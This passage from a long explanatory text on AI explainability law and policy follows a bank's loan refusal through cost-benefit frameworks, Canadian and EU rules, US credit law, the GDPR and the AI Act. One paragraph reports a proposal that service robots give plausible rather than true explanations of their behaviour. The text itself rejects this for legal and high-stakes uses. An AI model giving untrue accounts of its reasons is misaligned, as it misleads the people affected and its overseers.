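In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, started from the explanations people demand from one another. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore require new doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, and stop requiring it as the doctors gain experience.

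They found that society tends to consider an explanation obligatory under three conditions:

- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an account, but a client whose money they lose may be entitled to one.
- Someone can act on the answer, for example by compensating the victim or deciding better next time. A casino gains nothing from hearing why a gambler bet on red.
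- There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used bad inputs, as when a lender never checks the credit report, or the result may be inexplicable, or the decision-maker may have an incentive to abuse its position.

A refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because applicants who see only their own refusal may have no grounds to suspect an error until they hear the reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues soften this condition by treating all three as matters of degree, so they require less evidence of error when the injury is more serious and easier to put right.

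Their best-known example is a smart toaster. They warn that if the toaster had to explain why it judged the bread done, a company might not make it, either because the engineering is too hard or for fear of legal trouble. They expect that requiring explanations for every decision by every system would burden small companies most and push developers towards models that are easy to explain but perform worse. For loans, they reach the opposite conclusion, that society may be willing to accept a slightly less accurate model if people can then verify that it doesn't discriminate.

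As a starting point, they propose that an AI system should be able to give an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human. A bank could not avoid giving reasons for refusing a loan by leaving the decision to software, and toaster makers would have no new duty to explain. But a loan officer can usually reconstruct the reasons for a refusal months later, whereas a model keeps no record unless its designers arranged for one. The bank therefore has to decide how much it will be able to explain before it knows who will contest a decision.

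### Three steps and seven costs

Beaudouin and colleagues, whose definitions of transparency and explainability appeared earlier, turned this reasoning into a procedure:

1. Describe the context. Who will receive the explanation, and how much expertise and time do they have? What harm could the system do? Which laws and fundamental rights apply? Does the system need explanations in order to work, for instance to win users' trust or a safety certificate?
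2. Find out which technical tools are available. These include post-hoc methods such as LIME, and models that developers design from the start to be easier to explain.
3. Choose the level and form of global and local explanation, taking the costs into account.

Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost. The right-hand column applies them to the loan model.

| Cost | For the loan model |
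|---|---|
| Designing the explanation function | Engineers have to build and test a way of producing reasons, perhaps a different one for each country |
| Less accurate predictions | The bank chooses a simpler model that misjudges more borrowers |
| Creating and storing logs | The bank pays to keep the data behind every decision, which may conflict with privacy law |
| Loss of trade secrets | Competitors learn how the bank or its vendor assesses risk |
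| Conflict with security and other policies | Fraudsters learn which details to falsify |
| Less freedom to decide differently later | Having given one applicant a reason, the bank is under pressure to apply it to the next |
| Slower innovation | The bank launches the model later |

They hold that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs, and that the best form is the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. Since many of these benefits and costs have no price, they suggest rating each as low, medium or high. The benefits generally rise with the harm the system could do.

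Money laundering illustrates how much harm might result if requiring explainability makes models less accurate. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks have given explainability as one reason for not introducing better detection systems, so requiring fully explainable models could let a lot of criminal money through. These figures indicate the size of the problem, but not how much more a black box would catch.

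The list also depends on whose costs one counts. Losing the freedom to decide differently later hurts the bank but benefits applicants, because they want the bank to treat similar cases alike.

### A film, a loan and a car

Suppose a streaming service recommends a film. The viewer will think about the recommendation for a few seconds, and the worst likely harm is a wasted evening. The service can easily look up which of the viewer's past choices influenced the recommendation most. Showing a line such as "because you watched three thrillers" costs the service little, and Beaudouin and colleagues see little social benefit in requiring more. But a hotel that depends on a travel site's rankings for bookings has far more at stake than the viewer, and EU law requires such sites to describe the main parameters of their rankings to the businesses they list.

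Applying the first step to the refused loan gives several audiences. The applicant has no technical training and a lot to lose, but has time to read a letter. In many countries the law also entitles the applicant to some account of the decision. The loan officer has a few minutes per case, and the validator may have weeks.

The second step depends on the model. The bank can explain any refusal with almost no extra work if it uses the points table. With the thousand trees, it can search for a counterfactual or calculate an attribution, but it then has to check that the result is accurate.

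In the third step, the bank might decide to send every refused applicant a letter that names income and debt as the main reasons and says the application would have been approved if their debts had been £15,000. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that counterfactuals about things the applicant can't change, such as "What would happen if I were male?", can reveal discrimination, so the validator should ask such questions even if the letter leaves them out. The validator and the supervisor would also receive full documentation as a global explanation. The bank would log each application's data and score so that it could reconstruct a disputed refusal, and would have to decide how long to keep these records.

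The third system is a car that steers and brakes for itself while a driver supervises. If a cyclist appears ahead and the car does not slow down, the driver immediately needs to know only that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist. A display of the objects the car has detected could be enough, because the driver would see that the cyclist was missing and brake. A fuller account of the sensors would take up the time the driver has left to act.

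If the car hits the cyclist, a crash investigator will need far more detail than the driver did, and will have months to examine every part of the car's decision-making and find out why it didn't slow down. Beaudouin and colleagues expect the authorities to require the source code and anything else that might reveal the cause, even if it contains trade secrets. The manufacturer also needs a recorder, like those on aircraft. One proposal they cite would keep only the last three hours of driving, because the volume of data is so large. That is long enough to investigate a crash, but may be too short to find out whether the car often fails to detect cyclists. No single explanation could serve both the driver and the investigator, and a compromise of medium length would suit neither.

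### Finding out what people need

The procedure works only if the organisation knows what its audiences want to know. Researchers usually find out by letting people try a prototype or a finished product, but that is late to discover, for example, that the system must keep a log. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, asked people earlier, using written tables that describe step by step how someone uses software to reach a goal. Thirteen employees of Avacon Netz, an electricity network company, read twelve of these tables and noted every step for which they wanted an explanation.

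The thirteen employees reported 153 explanation needs, 105 about a program for designing electrical grids and 48 about Microsoft Teams, although the Teams tables contained slightly more steps. The most common type, with 67 needs, concerned why the system behaved as it did, followed by 52 about how to operate it. Burgath and colleagues conclude that written descriptions can bring out explanation needs without a working system. Unfamiliarity may account for much of the gap between the two programs, because the company had only recently introduced the grid program, while the employees already used Teams every day. All thirteen had technical backgrounds, so other groups, such as loan applicants, might ask for different things.

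Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, argue that developers should consult representatives of everyone whose trust depends on the explanations. They describe a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. Its operator might ask why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and the answer could be that its sensors detected an obstacle. A nuclear inspector is more interested in whether the robot would ever break a safety rule, and might ask why it can't go to a spot beside a storage drum. To answer, the software would simulate going there and report which rule blocks it. They had not yet built this system, but the example illustrates that two audiences may need different functions, since a longer version of the operator's explanation would not help the inspector. They also suggest giving less detail in an emergency,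 when people need the time to avert the danger.

However, fitting an explanation to its audience can go too far. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot does something surprising, an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than a true one, provided it plausibly fits the robot's behaviour. When the explanation is for legal compliance or accident investigation, they insist on the true reason. A false reason may be harmless when a robot takes a detour, but not when a lender refuses a loan. The detail and wording of an explanation can reasonably depend on the audience, but for decisions like loans, its truth should not.

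### Rules that grade explanation

Several authorities have put this approach into rules and guidance. In the UK, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It lists five contextual factors: the domain the organisation works in, the decision's impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. The organisation uses these to choose which types of explanation to put first, such as the rationale for the decision, who is responsible for it, or what the organisation did to make it fair. The factors don't add up to a score, so the organisation has to use its judgment.

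Canada's federal government uses numbered levels instead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to give the people affected by a decision a meaningful explanation of how and why they made it. A department first answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of the four levels set out in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The last column of the table gives the explanation required by the original 2019 directive, which the government has since amended.

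| Level | Impact | Score | Explanation required in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | A general explanation of common results, for example on a web page |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Reasons for a refusal, if the person asks |
| III | High | 51–75% | Reasons with every refusal |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Reasons with every refusal |

The level also depends on how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department can't lower its level by adopting the safeguards that the level requires. Other duties rise with the level too, such as the requirement that outside experts review systems at levels II to IV. The directive covers federal institutions, so it would apply if a federal department refused the loan but not if a private bank did.

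The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, grades AI systems by how much they take over from people. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, level 1 covers systems that assist a human, level 2 covers systems that work with a human as a team, and level 3 covers advanced automation. EASA also separates the explanations that pilots or air traffic controllers need during operation from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or after it.

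OSFI published the final text of Guideline E-23, which applies to banks and insurers in Canada, on September 11, 2025, as the law firm Blakes reported. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027. Each institution creates its own risk scale, rather than using fixed tiers, and rates every model based on factors including portfolio size, the model's complexity and autonomy, and its impact on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs, and who can approve it. Institutions can exempt models of negligible risk from most of the requirements.

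OSFI expects institutions to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy, applicable regulations and potential impact on customers. The reviewer then assesses whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. A bank might require its loan model to give reasons for every refusal, but require none from a model that forecasts how much cash its ATMs need. The bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if those involved justify using the model.

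### When the better model is harder to explain

In a September 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider what a supervisor should do if a bank's best model falls short of the required level of explainability. The views are their own, not the institution's. They begin with a modest requirement, that developers justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

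Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and propose that supervisors could let banks use a complex model that doesn't fully meet the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. They would limit such waivers to models that fall only a little short, and would take into account how risky the use is. In return, the bank would have to test often whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, monitor its outputs, manage its data more strictly and strengthen human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme conditions. For uses with a large potential impact, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a serious flaw appeared.

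Models that calculate capital are a harder case. Capital is the bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors lose money. Supervisors let some banks estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. An error in a black-box model could leave the bank with too little capital to survive a crisis. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing black-box models only for certain types of risk and loan, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its required capital.

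An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard formula gives the bank £100 million of risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, counted according to their risk), while the bank's model gives £60 million. Under the 72.5% floor in Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, the bank must use £72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for black-box models, it would have to use £85 million. A higher floor reduces the damage if the model underestimates risk, but it also reduces the bank's benefit from an accurate model. A floor protects depositors, but it doesn't help loan applicants find out why the bank refused them.

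Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that grading requirements by risk, ironically, makes explainability matter most for the least explainable models. Supervisors tell banks to count complexity when they rate a model's risk, and to apply stricter requirements to riskier models, so a black box in an important role gets a high rating. The five-line points table, which anyone can read, would face lighter requirements than the model with a thousand trees.

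Heavier obligations for complex models are partly desirable, because they give a bank a reason to choose a simpler model when the two perform about equally well. They become a problem when no available method can meet the explainability requirement, since the rule then amounts to a ban that nobody has openly decided on. Waivers would make that decision explicit, but they cover only small shortfalls, so they would not help with the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the lack of explainability may confine banks to low-risk uses of large language models.

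### Who sets the level

Under OSFI's guideline, banks rate the risk of their own models. During the consultation, companies asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI replied that institutions could decide this themselves, based on how they use the model. An independent reviewer may challenge the rating, but usually works for the same bank.

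The bank pays for the explanations, while much of the benefit goes to applicants, so it is likely to overestimate the costs and underestimate the benefits. Beaudouin and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that regulation is necessary. For risky systems, they favour a procedure modelled on the safety rules for offshore oil rigs. The operator would list everything that could go wrong, propose countermeasures (including explanations) and try to convince an independent regulator that they are sufficient. The agreed measures would be binding, and the regulator could audit the operator and impose penalties. For less risky systems, an internal committee would be enough.

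Canada's directive reduces the problem in another way. Departments score themselves, but they all use the same questionnaire and have to publish the results, so outsiders can notice if two similar systems received different levels.

### Whether costs can outweigh a person's claim to reasons

Weighing total benefits against total costs can lead to a troubling result. In an invented example, a bank refuses 10,000 loan applicants a year, and a proper explanation costs £5 per applicant. One refusal in a hundred rests on an error that the explanation would expose, and correcting it is worth £300 to the applicant. The explanations cost £50,000 and bring benefits of £30,000, so they fail the test. If the bank therefore gave no explanations, 100 people a year would be wrongly refused loans and never find out why.

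One reply is that the calculation omits benefits such as deterring discrimination or helping the applicant plan a second application. Including them might reverse the result, but the applicant's claim to an explanation would still depend on the calculation, and would disappear if explanations became too expensive. Some people object to this dependence because they believe that anyone harmed by a decision is owed reasons, even when providing them costs more than it brings in.

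Beaudouin and colleagues partly allow for this objection, because the first step of their procedure is to ask which laws and fundamental rights apply. If the law gives applicants a right to reasons, the bank can treat that right as a minimum and use costs and benefits only to decide what to provide beyond it. But they also say that the ideal explanation is the one that maximises total benefits minus total costs, which would make the right one more benefit to weigh. The approach is much easier to defend if the right is a minimum, because the applicant then always gets the reasons and costs affect only how the bank provides them, such as by letter or through an interactive tool.

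### What a developer can comply with

A developer who asks how explainable a loan model must be learns very little from the answer "it depends." Canadian companies told OSFI that they wanted more guidance on explainability. OSFI added references to it at several stages of a model's life in its guideline, but set no minimum standard. Companies also asked about vendors that refuse to share documentation. OSFI made no exception for these cases, so a bank remains responsible for a black-box model that it bought. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes the task as proving to regulators how AI makes decisions. The guideline is less definite, because each institution decides how much explanation a given model needs.

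A bank can still comply with such a rule, and a supervisor can check compliance by asking whether the bank rated the model, wrote down an explainability requirement, gave reasons for it and had a reviewer confirm that the model met it. But the supervisor can't hold two banks to the same standard if each chose its own.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues suggest a way to make the standard measurable. They treat the explanation as a small model that predicts what the real model will do with a given case and with slightly altered versions of it. An auditor can compare these predictions with the real outputs and count how often they agree. A regulator could then require agreement in a certain proportion of cases, or in certain kinds of case, and let the system use more complicated logic for the few cases that require it.

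For the loan model, a supervisor might require that 99% of the changes suggested in refusal letters lead to approval when the bank runs the altered application through the model. Someone would still have to choose the percentage, and could choose a lower one for a film recommender. But the developer would know what to build, and the bank could check each letter before sending it.

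## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Some writers, consumer groups and several legislatures hold that an organisation that refuses someone a loan, a job or a public benefit owes that person its reasons, however complex its model. On this view, a bank that can't find out why its model gave an applicant a score of 70 should not use the model to refuse people. Those who think the amount of explanation should depend on context want the bank to give applicants reasons when the stakes justify the cost.

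### The philosophical argument

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are owed reasons for decisions about them. She uses an account of rights on which a person has a right if one of their interests is important enough to place a duty on others, and if that duty isn't too burdensome. She applies this account to *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. People need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know what happened so that they can correct mistakes and hold someone responsible. She considers this interest especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

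Vredenburgh argues that people need two kinds of explanation to advocate for themselves. A causal explanation gives the rules and facts that produced the decision. A normative explanation gives the institution's reasons for thinking those rules are justified. For the refused loan, the causal explanation is that the applicant earns less than £45,000, owes more than £15,000 and therefore scores 70. The normative explanation might be that borrowers in this position have often failed to repay.

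This reasoning gives a different answer in the invented case of the bank whose explanations cost £5 per applicant and failed the cost-benefit test. The bank can't refuse to explain its decisions just because the costs exceed the benefits. It would have to show that £5 per applicant is more than a lender can reasonably bear, which would be hard. The right isn't absolute, since a lender might reasonably refuse to give an explanation that cost thousands of pounds.

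The argument is weaker where people have alternatives. Someone refused a loan can try another bank, but someone who loses a public benefit can't apply for it elsewhere. The argument is still fairly strong for loans if most lenders buy their scores from the same few agencies, because a bad score then affects applications to other banks too.

### What people can do with reasons

Another argument is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of rights. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations in Europe, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see how a company reached a decision can't tell whether it was justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge it.

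Suppose the bank's records show debts of £20,000, but the applicant has already paid off £8,000 of them. The correct score is 50, and the bank should have approved the loan. A letter that mentions the debts, rather than only a score, gives the applicant a reason to check the figure. If the records are right, the applicant can learn from the same letter what to change before applying again. Reasons can also help people avoid pointless disputes. BEUC cites an earlier ruling of the EU's highest court that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

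Reasons can reveal discrimination, but indirect discrimination can be harder to find. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender would have approved them if they were 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but now has evidence of age discrimination. A model can also disadvantage a group indirectly, for example by penalising postcodes where many of the group's members live. Each applicant would then receive a harmless-looking reason, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared results across many people, so individual reasons can't replace tests for bias.

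Officials need reasons too. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. The authorities followed the tools' results because "computer said so", and had no further explanation for the families or themselves.

### Specific reasons under US credit law

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles people to know why a lender refused them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The same duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

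The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out saying only that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

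The table shows how these rules would apply to four letters the bank might send the applicant who scored 70, if US law governed the loan.

| The letter's reason | Adequate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Your application did not reach our qualifying score." | No | Regulation B rejects this answer |
| "Our AI system rated your application as high risk." | No | The letter names no factor that the applicant could check or change |
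| "You have been in your current job for less than a year." | No | The reason is specific but false, since the applicant has a steady job |
| "The main reasons are your low income and the size of your debts." | Yes | Those two factors raised the score from 30 to 70 |

The adequate letter is still not very helpful. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank need not mention that debts of £15,000 would have led to approval.

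The bank also has some choice over which reasons to call the principal ones. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts comparing the applicant, factor by factor, either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. Under the points table, people who only just qualify would mostly have low incomes and small debts, so compared with them this applicant stands out only for debt. Half of all applicants have higher incomes, so compared with all applicants this one stands out for income too. As with Shapley values, the explanation depends on the reference group.

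### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex to understand. It added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to confirm that these are accurate, which may not be possible for some models.

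Circular 2023-03 concerned the government's sample form, a checklist of common reasons for refusal. The Bureau warned lenders not to tick a box that didn't match the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. Our bank could make a similar mistake by ticking the form's "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because the points table takes no account of the amount requested.

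Neither circular is in effect in 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, though the government's small business advocates noted in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the Bureau did not question the guidance's content or conclusions.

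The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it remains in force, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms. Much of the content of Circular 2023-03 is also in an appendix to Regulation B, which says that ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough. There is no longer an official statement that a model's complexity is no defence. But the regulation contains no exception for complex models, so a lender that tried this defence would have to persuade a court to create one.

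### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's right covers much more than credit. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. All three require safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

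Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their personal data. For automated decisions of this kind, it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, and recitals do not by themselves create binding duties. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people only a right to general information about how a system works. National courts often ruled similarly. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not how they applied to the individual.

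### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her. It gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but it refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

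In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

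The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much explanation the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Its explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to obtain.

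The judges reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step gives them that understanding, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the process is complex, the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a way the person can understand.

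For a credit score, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Our bank could therefore probably comply by listing the data it used and adding that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been £15,000. Sending the applicant all thousand decision trees would not comply, but sending the five-line points table might, because most people can follow its formula.

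Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why it had reported a good score to CK when the refusal was based on a bad assessment. However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list, so CK gained no general right to other people's scores. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false may still need a regulator or a court to check it.

### Trade secrets and human involvement

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its model is a trade secret. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, it must show the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Because this has to be decided case by case, the judges found that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. US judges have sometimes deferred more to secrecy.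 Górski gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted its use in sentencing even though its workings were secret, because the trial judge had separate reasons for the sentence.

A bigger gap is that the GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might argue that the right doesn't apply because a loan officer made the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this defence in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If our bank bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone who reached 60, the agency's scoring would count as an automated decision. If loan officers seriously considered each case and often disagreed with the score, the GDPR right might not apply.

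The EU has largely closed this gap for consumer credit. Under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can request a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski observes that the Directive leaves terms such as "logic" vague, but *Dun & Bradstreet*, which interpreted similar language in the GDPR, is a natural guide to them.

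### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by people with the help of AI. Under the consolidated text of *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can request an explanation if three conditions hold:

- An organisation that uses an AI system, which the Act calls the deployer, made the decision on the basis of the system's output.
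- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems for recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud (Leaseurope, 2026, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). Deployers must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a manager rejects a job candidate partly because software ranked the candidate 40th, the employer would have to explain the ranking's role and the reasons for the rejection. The employer has this duty even if another company built the software.

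Article 86 does not cover AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. Some systems that would otherwise be on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk because they do only minor or preparatory work. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives the example of software that sorts CVs into a searchable database.

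Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. It is likely to be used mainly in cases like the rejected job candidate's, where a person makes the decision but relies on AI.

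BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer believes it owes no explanation, BEUC would require it to say why by a short deadline. BEUC also wants explanations of decisions to contain enough information for people to recognise breaches of the AI Act and complain to a regulator.

### When Article 86 applies

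The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed some of the Act's requirements. For systems listed in Annex III, the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now apply from 2 December 2027.

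Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the new regulation changes the dates only of obligations it specifically addresses. On its face, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators chose which parts of the law to delay and did not delay Article 86. They said they delayed those parts because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and an employer hardly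 needs either to tell a candidate why it rejected them. The deployer's reading fits the text better, because a system becomes high-risk through the classification rules, not merely by appearing in Annex III, so people would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Two further provisions weaken the right. Deployers' duty to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them has been postponed, so people may not know that they have something to ask about. The Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let an employer keep using a 2026 recruitment system unchanged after December 2027 without owing explanations under Article 86. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

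### Colorado and California

US states are beginning to extend the duty to explain decisions beyond credit. Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the law requires organisations to explain consequential decisions.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making have the same compliance date. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A person can ask a business what logic it applied to their data and how it used the output. But California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, so many bank loans may fall outside these rules.

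### Is a counterfactual enough?

Some supporters of a right to reasons think organisations can satisfy it without revealing much about their models, and Wachter and colleagues recommend using counterfactuals to do so. On this view, "we would have approved the loan if your debts had been £15,000" gives the applicant most of what they need. The judges' suggestion about credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet* somewhat supports this view.

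However, a counterfactual can hide an error. Imagine an applicant with a low income and small debts whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. Under the points table, the score is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65, so the bank refuses. Without the missed payment, the score would be 50. A higher income would also lower the score, to 45, even with the missed payment still counted. If the bank writes only "we would have approved you with an income of £45,000", the statement is true, but the applicant doesn't learn about the false record.

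Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk. So does listing all the data the model used, which people can request under the GDPR. US law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decision. A letter saying that lower debts would have led to approval does not tell the applicant that low income counted most against them. A bank subject to both laws could give the main reasons first, then the most useful changes the applicant could make.

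### Knowing a rule and knowing whether it is fair

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argue that knowing the rule behind a decision is not enough to tell whether the rule is justified. People usually judge a rule by whether it makes sense to them. Low income and high debt seem like good reasons to refuse a loan, so an applicant may accept them without evidence. But machine learning often finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. If a model penalised people who applied late at night, the bank could state the rule clearly and the applicant would still not know whether it was fair.

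Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to explain how they developed the model as well as how it works. Organisations should record why they chose the data, target and design, so that others can assess those choices. A letter to an applicant can't contain all of this, and most applicants couldn't check it.

This objection shows that reasons are insufficient, but they are still useful because people can't challenge a rule about late-night applications until someone tells them about it. Vredenburgh's normative explanation is meant to address the same gap, since it requires the bank to say why it considers the rule justified. Checking whether that justification is true requires testing the model and examining its records, which regulators and independent validators are better placed to do than applicants.

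### Technical explanations as a legal fiction

Górski argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but tell people nothing they can use. A bank that tells an applicant "income: 30 points, debt: 10 points" may believe it has explained the refusal, but the applicant doesn't know what to do with the numbers. Górski adds that such explanations mainly serve developers, and cites research in which lawyers struggled to understand them.

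Górski's alternative is "justifiable AI". We expect judges to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the verdict, not to report which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than note that an expert gave an opinion. Górski likewise wants a bank to set out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads to the refusal. For our applicant, the bank might write that it considers debts above £15,000 too risky on an income below £45,000, give repayment figures for similar borrowers, and explain how to challenge the decision.

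Such a letter would help the applicant more than a list of weights, but it could be false. Judges can write persuasive opinions that conceal their real motives, and a bank could write a sensible justification for a refusal when its model had relied on something else. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment guards against this by requiring companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A bank can do this easily if it uses a points table, but if it uses a black box, it must first work out what the model did, and its letter can be no more reliable than the method used to find out.

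## The case for using only interpretable models when stakes are high

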